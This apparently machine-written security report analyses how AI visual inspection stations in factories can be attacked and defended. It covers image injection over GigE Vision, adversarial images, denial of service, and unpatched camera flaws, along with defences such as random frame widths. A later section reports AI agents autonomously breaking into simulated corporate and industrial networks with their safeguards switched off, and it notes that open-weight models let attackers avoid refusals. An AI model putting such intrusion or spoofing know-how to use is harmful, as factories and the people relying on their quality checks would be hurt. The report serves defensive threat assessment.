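# Adversarial image injection and denial-of-service attacks on AI visual inspection in factories

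## How a camera inspection station decides whether a part passes

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects. Older systems apply rules that an engineer writes for each product. Newer ones run a model, a program trained on example images to tell good parts from bad. The inspection station consists of the camera, the lighting, the computer, the model and the mechanism that removes bad parts. The computer is often an industrial PC, a ruggedised machine beside the line that receives the images and runs the model. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer built to control machinery, drives the conveyor and the reject gate.

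These devices exchange images and verdicts over a network. An attacker who reaches that network from outside may be able to feed the model false images, or overload the camera and the industrial PC so that verdicts arrive late or not at all.

Sources differ on how common such stations are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on US Census Bureau data, found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. *Census*, Modern Distribution Management's trade summary of the same survey, reported that manufacturers fell below the national average. The OECD, which interviewed European companies and business associations up to April 2025, called adoption in EU manufacturing modest and highly fragmented.

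Industry surveys give much higher figures. Cognex, which makes machine vision equipment, surveyed more than 500 manufacturers, equipment builders and system integrators and found that 57% already used AI in machine vision (BriefGlance, *Cognex Report*, 2026). Vision Systems Design's *Unlocking AI-Driven Machine Vision* (2026) lists automotive, electronics and logistics as the leading sectors. In a Deloitte survey, quality was the area of manufacturing where AI was most widespread, at 62%. People who answer a vision vendor's survey probably own vision equipment already, so the 57% describes that market and is weak evidence about factories in general. None of these surveys counted inspection stations. AI inspection is probably still a minority practice across manufacturing as a whole, but familiar on car and electronics lines.

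One documented station, DVQI (DarwinAI Visual Quality Inspection), checks assembled circuit boards. This account comes from *DVQI* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper written entirely by people from the company that built the station. An operator first inserts a "golden board", which is known to have no defects, and a neural network finds every component on it and stores a profile of each. When a production board arrives, the system photographs it, and a second network compares each component with its counterpart on the golden board to detect whether it is missing, skewed, wrong or mounted with its polarity reversed. A screen then shows the suspected defects to an operator. In its first year at one large manufacturer, DVQI inspected about 55.5 million components on more than 90,000 boards.

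### From the trigger to the reject gate

DVQI takes about 20 seconds to inspect a board eight inches square and about 40 seconds for a twenty-inch board, but many conveyor lines allow only a fraction of a second per part. Stations on these lines have much the same layout. In the example from *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025), cameras send images to a PC over Ethernet, and programmable logic controllers (PLCs) operate the push rods and valves that move the parts.

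An inspection begins when a sensor beside the belt detects a part. The camera is often a little further along, so the station waits for the part to move into view. Cognex's *Input and Output Timing*, a manual page for a vision sensor, gives an example with a wait of 30 milliseconds (ms). If the belt speed varies, the station can use an encoder instead of a fixed wait. The encoder emits a pulse each time the belt moves a set distance (Hudson, 2018, *Simplifying Sequencing and Control for Machine Vision*).

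The lamp then lights the part and the camera exposes its sensor. In *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection*, Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski (2025) used a 15 ms exposure on their test station.

Next the image travels to the industrial PC, commonly under GigE Vision, a standard for controlling industrial cameras and sending their images over Ethernet. The transfer time is the image size divided by the link speed. A two-megapixel image with one byte per pixel holds 16 million bits, so it takes 16 ms to cross a gigabit link, which carries a billion bits per second. *Latency*, a support page from the camera maker JAI, works through an example of a line that allows only 10 ms for the whole inspection, less than the transfer alone would take.

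Inference, the step in which the model evaluates the image, varies most in duration. Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision*, timed several models on several machines. With the fastest software for each machine, a common object detector needed about 2 to 11 ms on graphics processors and 11 to 41 ms on Intel desktop processors. A model that labels every pixel of a larger image needed 182 ms to a second on the same Intel processors. These times exclude preparing the image and processing the output.

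Finally, the software compares the model's score with a threshold and sends the result to the PLC, which moves the gate. The table lists the time each step takes at a hypothetical station that runs an object detector on a mid-range desktop processor. The preparation, threshold and gate times are assumptions; the others come from the sources above.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait after the trigger | 30 ms | 30 ms |
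| Lighting and exposure | 15 ms | 45 ms |
| Transfer of the image | 16 ms | 61 ms |
| Preparation of the image | 5 ms | 66 ms |
| Inference | 23 ms | 89 ms |
| Threshold and rules | 1 ms | 90 ms |
| Signal to the PLC | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Movement of the gate | 50 ms | 150 ms |

Some real stations are faster than the 100 ms that this one needs to reach the PLC, and others are slower. Maślanka and colleagues measured average responses of 55 to 59 ms. An Austrian flooring line gets a result for each board in 80 ms, according to Vision Systems Design's *Manufacturer Installs In-Line Machine Vision System to Inspect Wood Flooring*. Both use smart cameras, which run the model inside the camera instead of on a separate PC. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports a slower kitchen-appliance line, which takes half a second from capture to display. Inference takes half of that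 time and network transfer takes the rest.

The first limit on these times is the cycle time, the time between one part and the next. If parts on the imagined line sit 30 cm apart on a belt moving at one metre per second, the cycle time is 300 ms, long enough to run the whole sequence twice. The test station of Maślanka and colleagues handled 700 to 950 parts a minute, which leaves only 63 to 86 ms per part. A station that needed longer would have to start on the next part before finishing the last, and this overlap can cause problems. The sensor in Cognex's manual rejects any trigger that arrives during the wait or the exposure for the previous part, and signals an error. If its output pulses last longer than the cycle time, two passes in a row merge into one long signal, or the lines for "pass" and "fail" are both on at once.

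The other limit is the deadline at the gate. As Eiynck, King and Maves point out, nobody needs the result until the part reaches the reject mechanism. Delavari, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware Cross-Layer Adaptation for O-RAN-Enabled Industrial Systems*, express the available time as a fraction:

time available = distance from camera to gate ÷ belt speed

On the imagined line, the gate is half a metre past the camera, and a part takes 500 ms to reach it. The station needs 120 ms from the start of the exposure, which leaves 380 ms to spare. Doubling the belt speed cuts this margin to 130 ms.

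A station can meet the deadline for one part and still miss it for later ones. Suppose the PC's share of the work takes 350 ms per image instead of 29 ms. The first verdict still reaches the gate in time. But a part arrives every 300 ms, so each one waits 50 ms longer than the one before, and the third part passes the gate before its verdict has taken effect. As Hudson notes, several parts may also be between the camera and the gate at once. The controller has to match each verdict to the right part. If it simply applies verdicts as they come in, a late "reject" can remove a good part and let the bad one through.

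### Kinds of model

A defect classifier gives one label to a whole image. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station at Bosch that uses one to find bent fuel injector needles. The classifier sorts images of the shaft into "Rotation OK" and "Rotation Bad", and in testing it recognised all 46 images of bad shafts. A classifier needs examples of each class, but bad parts are scarce in a well-run factory. Bosch had 454 images of bad shafts and 7,479 of good ones.

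An object detector finds objects in an image, draws a box around each, and attaches a label and a confidence score. DVQI uses one to locate components. Bosch uses a segmentation model, which also outlines the defect, to find scratches and marks on the needle's seat. A defect's location matters because the same mark may be harmless in one place but unacceptable on a sealing edge.

An anomaly detector is a model trained only on images of good parts, and it flags whatever differs from them. One widely used design, PatchCore, stores features of those images and measures how far a new image lies from them. Anomaly detectors can in principle catch new kinds of defect, but they often raise many false alarms. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them and measured what share of good parts each would pass if the factory accepted missing 2% of the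 bad ones. The best result was 83%, on a set of metal parts. On a dataset from real production with more than 20 types of defect, PatchCore would pass 16.5%, leaving people to check more than four in five good parts by hand.

### Thresholds, escapes and false rejects

Whatever the model, its output is usually a number, and the station rejects a part when that number, the defect score, reaches a threshold. Two errors follow. An escape is a defective part that passes inspection. A false reject is a good part that is thrown out or sent for rework. The rates are:

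escape rate = defective parts passed ÷ all defective parts

false reject rate = good parts rejected ÷ all good parts

Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts, and raising it does the reverse. An attacker who can change the scores can let bad parts through by pushing their scores below the threshold, or cause good parts to be rejected and wasted by pushing their scores above it.

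In the company's internal tests, DVQI had an escape rate of 3.7% and a false reject rate of 1.7%. If a station with those rates judges 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, it passes about 4 defective parts and rejects about 168 good ones. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected parts are good because good parts far outnumber defective ones, which is why factories work so hard to reduce false rejects.

The rules applied after the model strongly affect which parts pass at the Bosch station. The station photographs each needle from 18 angles with two cameras. When any single detection was enough for rejection, it caught all 104 defective needles in a test of 380, but it also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. Krishnaraj and Chopade added ten fixed rules, taken from existing quality standards, on the size, place, type and number of marks that a needle may have. False rejects fell to 10.9%, and the station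 still caught all 104 defective needles. With a sample of that size, the true escape rate could still be up to about 3%. A separate rule for the shaft rejects a needle only if at least three images look bad. An attacker who changes one image may therefore not change the verdict, and the rules and thresholds need as much protection as the model.

### Inspection with a worker in the loop

Many stations are "AI-assisted", meaning the model flags suspect parts and a worker makes the final decision. With DVQI, the operator sees each suspected defect in a red box beside the matching piece of the golden board, and defective boards go to scrap or rework. The operator can mark a verdict as wrong, and the company uses these corrections to improve the model. DVQI's false reject rate was 0.11% during a month on one production line. The paper's wording suggests that this rate is per component, which would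 mean less than one false flag per board, compared with about ten at the 1.7% rate from internal testing.

Review of this kind mainly corrects false rejects. A part that the model passes raises no flag, so the worker has no particular reason to look at it. Chung and colleagues give no escape rate for the month on the line, and to measure one, somebody would have had to re-inspect boards that had passed. An attack that makes good parts look bad therefore puts images of those parts on a worker's screen within minutes, while one that makes bad parts look good can go unnoticed until a later test or a customer complaint. Even when a part is flagged, the worker has to look at the part itself to find out whether the picture on the screen is false.

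### Attacks on the truth of a decision and on its arrival

Image injection means putting an image, or part of one, into the inspection system in place of what the camera saw. In the simplest case, an attacker replays a stored picture of a good part while defective ones go by. The model may then work perfectly and still give the wrong answer about the part on the belt. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit the model's weaknesses and make it misjudge the image. Both attacks aim to make the station's decision wrong, and they can be combined, since injection is one way to get an adversarial image to the model.

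A denial-of-service attack makes a device or service too busy, or unable, to do its work, so the station's decision on a part can arrive late or not at all. A latency attack also delays the decision, but it uses an input image designed to make the model take much longer than usual to answer.

A late verdict may be as bad for sorting as a wrong one. Delavari and colleagues count an inspection as successful only if the verdict is correct and arrives before the part reaches the sorting point. In their simulated factory, the smallest allocation of network and computing capacity was the most efficient at a belt speed of 1.0 metre per second. At 1.5 metres per second, it produced no useful output because it had no margin left. A station can therefore seem to work well until shortly before it fails, and an attacker only has to remove the remaining margin to make it fail.

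Engineers can set up the line to fail open, which means it passes parts when the station returns no valid decision. A denial-of-service attack then lets defective parts through without the attacker altering any images. If they set it to fail closed, the line holds those parts back, and the same attack stops production or fills the reject bin with good parts.

An attacker can carry out all of these attacks remotely, either through access to the network or by exploiting a known flaw in a camera. Someone at the production line can also tamper with the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a part or moving a lamp. Checking that an image came from the camera won't detect these physical attacks, because the camera is recording a real change. But they have to work through a real lens, on a moving part, and at Bosch from 18 angles.

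Even accidental changes in lighting can do harm. Maślanka and colleagues varied the ambient light by 20% in either direction, and accuracy stayed above 93% with slightly more false rejects. Baitieva and colleagues found larger effects for some anomaly detectors on photographs of engine blades taken under changed lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. One detector's score for telling good blades from bad ones fell from 73 to 56, where 50 is no better than guessing. The two kinds of attack also overlap. Hudson describes timing controllers for lights and cameras that engineers can set up through a web browser. An attacker who gains access to such a controller can alter the lighting without entering the building.

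## Finding out who could reach the camera and the industrial PC

To protect a station, a factory first has to work out which people and devices could reach it and what each could do there. An assessor can list these threats by following an image from the lens to the reject gate and noting, at every point where the image or the verdict could change, what access and knowledge an attacker would need. The table lists these points and requirements for a station with a separate industrial PC.

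| Point | What an attacker could change | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Exposure, image area, or the firmware that produces the image | A login on the camera, or a flaw that makes a login unnecessary | The camera's settings, but nothing about the model |
| Network link | The image on its way to the PC, or whether it arrives | A device on the same part of the network | The image format and, for a replay, a picture of a good part; almost nothing for flooding |
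| PC memory | The image after it arrives and before the model reads it | Administrator rights on the PC | How and when the inspection software handles each image |
| PC storage | Reference images, and images kept for retraining | Permission to write to the folders, on the PC or on a server | Which files the station uses |
| Model file | The model itself | Permission to replace the file, or control of the place where updates come from | The model's design, for a subtle change; almost nothing to swap in an old or broken file |
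| Thresholds and rules | The score at which the station rejects a part | A login for the inspection software | Which setting to change |

Changing the threshold is probably the easiest way to let defective parts through, because the attacker doesn't have to alter any image. Stored reference data also matters, because one altered golden-board profile at the DVQI station would affect every later board of that type.

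Permission to read files matters as well as permission to change them. An attacker who copies the model file can prepare a white-box attack, made with full knowledge of the model, and practise it on another computer for as long as necessary. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and has to experiment on a similar model or send images to the station and watch the verdicts. The threat list should therefore cover everyone who can read the model, the saved images or the scores, including copies in backups and on contractors' laptops.

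MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes two free catalogues that can serve as checklists. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, such as fooling a model, copying it or tampering with its training data. ATT&CK covers ordinary computer intrusion. Checking an inspection station requires both, because in most rows of the table the attacker has to break into a computer or a camera before attacking the model.

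### Routes in from outside

Remote maintenance is often the most direct route to the inspection station. The supplier of a vision system may keep a connection open so its engineers can adjust the model or fix faults. Anyone who takes over the supplier's account or laptop reaches the station with the supplier's rights. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts traffic into the factory but does not protect against an infected computer at the supplier's end. The industrial security company Nozomi Networks warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices that connect to it. For each supplier, the threat list should record where the connection ends, whether it stays open permanently, who holds the account, and whether anyone at the factory can see what the supplier is doing.

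The office network is another route, since factories connect it to the production network to exchange orders, quality reports and backups. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) covers two simulated attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its teams gained control of both organisations' Windows domains, which manage accounts across their computers. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to show how often this would work at a factory. But if an industrial PC belongs to the same domain as the office computers, an attacker who controls the domain can usually log on to the PC as an administrator without exploiting a flaw in it. The main defence is to separate the networks.

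Engineers set up cameras and inspection jobs from an engineering workstation. It may hold the configuration software, saved passwords, backups and a copy of the model. If it's a laptop, engineers may carry it between sites. An attacker who controls the workstation may not need to attack the camera.

### Nine flaws in Cognex cameras

In 2025 Nozomi reported nine flaws in the Cognex IS2000M-120, a smart camera that factories use to inspect parts, check that they are present and read barcodes. Cognex confirmed that the flaws affect the In-Sight 2000, 7000, 8000 and 9000 series running firmware 5.x through 6.5.1. The same versions of In-Sight Explorer, the Windows program that engineers use to configure these cameras, are also vulnerable.

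Nozomi describes three kinds of attacker:

- Someone on the same part of the network, with no login, could intercept the traffic between the camera and an engineer's computer and take over the camera completely.
- Someone with a restricted account on the camera could create an administrator account and gain full control.
- Someone with limited access to the engineering workstation, and none to the camera, could alter the camera's saved backups. These include its jobs, the instructions it follows when it inspects a part. The altered job would start running when an administrator restored the backup.

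The tampered backup could cause trouble long after the attacker has gone, and might do so when staff are restoring a camera after some other fault or attack.

Nozomi warns of downtime and process errors but does not describe a test in which a camera passed defective parts. An attacker with full control could probably achieve that simply by changing the job. Because a smart camera runs the model itself, controlling one gives access to most of the points in the table at once. One of the nine flaws causes a denial of service instead. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54860* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, it can make the service for firmware upgrades and reboots unreachable. INCIBE mentions no effect on inspection itself, so the main harm would come when someone needed to restart or repair the camera remotely.

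Cognex does not plan to release patches. It calls these cameras legacy products that are not meant for new applications and recommends the newer In-Sight 2800, 3800 and 8900 series. That recommendation is little help to a factory that already has the old cameras. Nozomi notes that the IS2000M-120 was still on sale, and SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* reports that the affected cameras remain in wide use.

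SecurityWeek also reports that these cameras typically sit in closed environments, so attackers cannot exploit the flaws directly from the internet. That is probably true of most installations, but all three attackers Nozomi describes are already inside the factory network or on the workstation. They could have got in through remote maintenance or the office. Nozomi also rates two of the nine flaws as exploitable from outside the camera's own part of the network by anyone with a low-privileged account. A factory that relies on a closed network should check that it is closed by tracing every connection to the camera.

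### A camera that records stoppages

Cameras that don't inspect parts belong on the threat list too. Nozomi Networks' *Unpatched Vulnerabilities in Production Line Cameras May Allow Remote Surveillance* covers the CHOCO TEI WATCHER mini, a camera made by the Japanese company Inaba Denki Sangyo that records short production stoppages so engineers can find their causes. Nozomi found four flaws, which affect all versions.

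An attacker who can reach the camera over a network can watch live video, listen to the sound, and delete or alter recordings without a password. CISA's March 2025 advisory, *Inaba Denki Sangyo CHOCO TEI WATCHER mini*, adds that an attacker could change the camera's settings. Only one of the four flaws requires physical access (to the memory card). The manufacturer offered no patch when Nozomi published its findings. JVN (2025), a Japanese database of software flaws, lists workarounds such as blocking untrusted networks with a firewall and allowing only authorised people to use the camera.

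Such a camera could help an attacker prepare. Nozomi points out that the live video could reveal shift changes and unattended machines. It might also show how fast the line runs and what a good part looks like, which would help someone planning to replay images. After causing a stoppage with a denial-of-service attack, the attacker could delete the recording of it, and engineers would lose evidence they need to tell the attack from an ordinary fault.

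### The record of real attacks

The published reports on these two products contain no confirmed attack on a factory. When CISA issued its advisory on the Inaba Denki camera, it had received no reports of anyone publicly exploiting the flaws. SecurityWeek describes Nozomi's three Cognex scenarios as theoretical.

The scarcity of known incidents is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. If an attacker made a station pass defective parts, the factory would probably suspect the lighting, a worn tool or the model before an intruder. An overloaded camera network looks much like a faulty switch. Companies that did discover an attack would also have little reason to tell their customers that the inspection had been unreliable. An assessor therefore can't estimate the likelihood of an attack by counting known incidents, and has to judge it mostly from who could get in and what they would gain.

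### A worked example: the VALU3S inspection cell

VALU3S, a European research project on testing the safety and security of automated systems, published much of a threat list for a real inspection cell. The project's *UC11* describes the cell, which the vehicle maker Otokar developed to check that all 2,500 to 3,000 parts of a vehicle's bare metal body are present. A server uses the design data to generate a synthetic picture of the body from each camera position. Robots then move the cameras to those positions, and software compares each photograph with the matching synthetic picture. An attacker could corrupt either picture, so the project planned to tamper with stored data and with data sent from the server to the PC that runs the cell.

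VALU3S's *Evaluation Scenarios* lists five scenarios. Three involve corrupted data: from the cameras and safety sensors, from the PLC, and across the network through interception, redirection or flooding. The other two cover safe robot movement and anomaly detection. VALU3S's *Manipulation of Sensor Data* says that false camera data leads to wrong quality results, while false safety-sensor data can make a robot hit a person. A threat list for an inspection station should therefore include any safety equipment on the same network, even if an attacker would only be interested in the cameras.

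The project also set pass conditions for each test. VALU3S's *UC11_R_49* gives the conditions for the network tests, and its *UC11_TC_33*, *UC11_TC_34* and *UC11_TC_16* give those for the image and fault tests. A later journal article, *A novel verification tool suite for industrial robotic systems evaluation results* (Erdoğmuş and Yayan, 2026), reports some results for the same cell. The table compares these results with the pass conditions.

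| Planned test | Condition for passing | Result from Erdoğmuş and Yayan |
|---|---|---|
| Try to read traffic on the local network | The tester cannot read it | None |
| Flood the local network | The system detects and isolates the attacker | None |
| Try to redirect traffic with false address messages | Security systems protect the network switches | None |
| Put faults into recorded camera images | The quality system detects and reports them | A separate detector judged 42 of 48 images correctly |
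| Vary the type and strength of the faults | The quality system identifies which faults the tester used | The detector named the right type in 32 of 40 images |
| Put a known fault into the running system | A model classifies it with at least 95% accuracy | None under these conditions |

The network tests are therefore plans without published results. VALU3S states in its introduction to a video interview about the cell that the project had implemented fault and attack injection, but it gives no results.

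For the image tests, Erdoğmuş and Yayan took 293 photographs from the cell's cameras and added nine kinds of fault at various strengths. Three kinds of random noise raised the number of parts the inspection software counted as visible by an average of 4.61%. The software had counted 2,381 visible parts in the clean photographs, so if the percentage is relative to that number, the noise added about 110. The software re-examines a body only when it finds more than a certain number of parts missing, so noise could let an incomplete body continue down the line. Two other kinds of fault made the software count fewer parts, which would cause false rejects. Motion blur had almost no effect.

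The study tested generic image faults, not adversarial images, but its results show that an attacker might cause escapes at this cell with plain noise, without knowing how the software works.

Erdoğmuş and Yayan also report "95.39% robustness in fault detection". This figure is 100 minus 4.61, and it measures how little the noise changed the count of parts, not the share of faults detected. The detector scored 87.5% for spotting a faulty image and 80% for naming the fault. Naming was tested on only 40 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, which is still below the 95% that VALU3S required in its test on the running system.

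The written conditions are a useful model, but a factory copying them should change the flooding test, which sets no time limit for isolating the attacker. The Otokar cell takes around 20 minutes to inspect a vehicle, so a delay of a few seconds may not matter there. On a conveyor where each part reaches the gate in half a second, the same delay would let several parts pass without a valid verdict. The condition should state how many late or missing verdicts the factory will accept during the attack.

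The planned response to unexpected network activity is also a problem. The plan is to shut the system down safely and continue with a back-up server, so an attacker could trigger a shutdown by creating unusual traffic. If the back-up server shares the same network, a flood of traffic will probably reach it too. The test should therefore continue until the cell is inspecting vehicles again.

### How AI agents change the skill an attacker needs

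AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, greatly weaken a common reason for rating an attack as unlikely in a threat list, namely that it would take an expert weeks of work.

The best evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

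The models started from a computer with access to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research department. An attacker moving from a factory's office network to its industrial PCs would face a similar task.

Several test conditions helped the models, according to Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a company today. The lack of cloud services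 may matter less for factories, where production networks often run on local equipment. Many factories also have nobody watching for intruders at night.

Zero Energy simulated a research company, not a factory. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. No earlier model had succeeded. Some targets remain difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and the model solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

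Safeguards limit what most people can do with these models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Attackers can avoid these safeguards by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. According to The Decoder, AISI found that open-weight models match the leading closed models of four to five months earlier on individual hacking tasks but are further behind in simulated networks. If these gaps hold, attackers could at some point in 2027 come close to the Zero Energy result with a model that has no safeguards.

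The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This is a concern for owners of the Cognex and Inaba Denki cameras, whose flaws are public and have no patches.

AI also speeds up the discovery of new flaws. The security company Forescout used it to find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours in the networking software of embedded devices, the small computers inside industrial equipment. Its researchers estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Manufacturers can use the same methods to find and fix flaws first, but the fixes only protect cameras that still receive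 updates.

To let defective parts through unnoticed, an attacker who has broken in must still understand the parts, the thresholds and the timing of the line. AISI's test did not cover this. An agent with administrator rights could probably learn much of it from files on the industrial PC. Stopping the station requires hardly any of this knowledge. Assessors should therefore rate each threat mainly by the access it needs and the damage it could do, and should no longer rate it lower because breaking in would take an expert.

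## False images on the link between camera and computer

An attacker who reaches the camera's network can replace the image between the camera and the model without altering either. Whether this works depends on how the industrial PC checks that an image came from the camera. On a GigE Vision station, the PC usually relies on details that anyone watching the network can copy.

### How GigE Vision carries images

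GigE Vision uses separate protocols for commands and images, according to *GigE Vision Standard*, a manual page from Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers. The PC changes settings and starts or stops the camera through the control protocol, GVCP. The camera sends its images through the stream protocol, GVSP.

Both run over UDP, a simple way of sending packets across a network. It keeps delays short because the two devices don't have to set up a connection first. But UDP gives the receiver no way to verify who sent a packet, because the sender fills in the source address itself.

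An image, or frame, is too big for one packet, so the camera splits it up. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, describe a camera whose frames were 1,936 pixels wide and 1,216 high. The camera first sent a leader packet that gave the frame's size, time and number. It then sent 263 packets of uncompressed pixels, each covering four or five rows, and a trailer packet that marked the end. The PC used the numbers in the packets to put the frame back together.

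The standard doesn't require the PC to check that these numbers run in sequence. According to Peri and Wool, the default software from the camera's maker, Allied Vision, doesn't check them, while MATLAB's image acquisition toolbox raises an error if somebody replays old frames. That check only stops careless attackers, since anyone who can watch the stream can work out the next number.

Cameras limit which program can control them. Basler's programming reference describes settings that reserve a camera for one "primary application". This keeps two programs from giving the camera conflicting commands, but a program needs no login or password to become the primary application.

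### What newer versions of the standard add

Newer versions of GigE Vision don't appear to add authentication, a way for each device to prove its identity. *GigE Vision*, a page from A3, the trade association that publishes the standard, lists the main changes since 2011, and none concerns security. Version 2.0 added faster links, compressed images and control of devices such as lights. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 added new data formats. Version 3.0, which the standard's committee approved in April 2026, added a faster way to stream images.

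A list of main changes may be incomplete, but a camera maker's manual supports the same conclusion. Balluff's *BVS CA-GT Technical Documentation* covers cameras that support GigE Vision versions 1.0 to 3.0. It warns that their GigE Vision traffic is unencrypted and that changing their settings requires no authentication, so anyone with network access might be able to do it. Another maker could add protection, so buyers should ask about it, because the version number alone doesn't guarantee it.

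GigE Vision 3.0 may bring a new weakness. Its new streaming method uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which puts image data straight into the PC's memory without involving the operating system. Vision Systems Design's *A3 Officially Releases GigE Vision 3.0, Opening New Possibilities in Machine Vision* (2026) lists lower processor load and shorter delays among the benefits. However, *ReDMArk*, a study of RDMA in data centres, found its security mechanisms insufficient and demonstrated packet injection by impersonation. Camera networks may differ from data centres, but the finding is a reason to test the new method before relying on it. Factories can also stay with the older stream protocol, which version 3.0 keeps.

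The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in 2027, might eventually force camera makers to encrypt the images their cameras send. *Closing the security loop*, a trade magazine editorial by Farmer, lists automatic encryption of transmitted data among the Act's requirements. But Balluff's manual names the Act among the standards its cameras follow while also warning of unencrypted traffic and making the company that builds the station responsible for securing the network, so a factory shouldn't assume that a compliant camera protects its images.

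### False frames, stripes and patches in a test car

Peri and Wool tested whether an attacker on a car's internal network could make the car stop by inserting a false stop sign or red light into the camera's images. They used a GigE Vision camera mounted in a Kia Niro. An object detector stood in for the driving software, so the car itself never braked. They replaced three different amounts of the image:

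- In a full-frame injection, the whole image was false.
- In a stripe injection, a horizontal band containing the sign replaced less than a tenth of the image.
- In a patch injection, only the sign was false. The rest of the band came from the previous genuine frame.

The detector recognised false signs of all three kinds. The attack ran on the computer already connected to the camera, so the experiment tested what the receiver would accept but not whether an attacker could break in.

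Peri and Wool then tried to catch the false images with passive detectors, which monitor the stream without changing it. Some checked the sizes, numbers and times in the packets. Others compared each frame with the one before, on the assumption that a real scene changes slightly from frame to frame but rarely changes abruptly.

Together, these detectors caught a crude attack that sent the same picture of a stop sign over and over. The picture never changed, its timestamps were wrong, and the scene jumped when the attack began and ended. But the check on frame numbers missed the start of the attack and raised a false alarm over a lost packet.

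Smaller changes were harder to catch. Peri and Wool tested two of the image detectors on 10,000 pairs of frames from their own drives and 100,000 pairs from a public collection of driving videos. On their own drives, the detector that compared the colours of successive frames caught every full-frame stop sign without a false alarm and still worked acceptably on stripes. The other detector tracked how small features moved and did very poorly on stripes, which covered few of those features. Neither detector did better than guessing on patches in the public videos.

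These comparisons would probably work even less well on a conveyor. A station photographs a new part each time against the same background. Good parts look alike, so a recorded image of a good part fits the sequence at least as well as a genuine image of a defective one.

The check for repeated images should transfer better. Two photographs of the same scene almost always differ slightly because of sensor noise, so an image that matches an earlier one pixel for pixel is very probably a copy. A station can easily store a short fingerprint of each image and look for repeats. An attacker who knew about the check could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy.

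### Changing the image width at random

Because passive detectors missed the patches, Peri and Wool developed an active defence. Before each frame, a separate unit sets the camera to a random frame width, then checks whether the frame that arrives has that width. An attacker who prepared a false frame in advance has to guess the width.

The possible widths are two pixels apart because of the pattern of colour filters on the sensor. One random bit gives a choice of two widths, two bits give four, and three bits give eight, from 1,936 pixels down to 1,922. The camera sometimes took one frame too long to change, so the unit accepted either of the last two widths it had requested. It catches a false frame only if both differ from the attacker's width:

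chance of catching one false frame = (1 − 1 ÷ number of widths)²

With eight widths, the chance of detecting a single false frame is (7/8)², or about 77%, so about 23% of such frames go unnoticed. The table compares the formula with the results from 3,871 false frames that Peri and Wool injected while driving by day and night, in the city and on highways.

| Random bits | Possible widths | Predicted share caught | Share caught in the car |
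|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 73% |

Peri and Wool describe the match between predicted and measured detection rates as close, but with one and two bits the defence caught clearly fewer frames than predicted. A factory that adopts the method should measure its own detection rate.

Stripes and patches do not trigger this alarm, because the leader packet still gives the correct width, but the false rows no longer line up. The inserted sign slants and may change colour, and the object detector usually fails to recognise it. With three bits, the predicted chance of spoiling a stripe or patch is 7/8. Peri and Wool checked this by inserting 204 photographs of stop signs into recorded frames. Most of the signs that survived were off by only two pixels.

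This is a strong defence for a car. Peri and Wool estimate that the software must see a stop sign for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second, to bring the car to a halt. With three bits, the longest full-frame injection that went unnoticed lasted four frames, which would be 0.2 seconds at that rate. Such runs occurred with a probability of 0.19%.

### One image can decide one part

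Four frames are harmless to the car, but they could let four defective parts through at a station that takes one image per part. An attacker who cares about one particular part may find a 23% chance of success worth taking.

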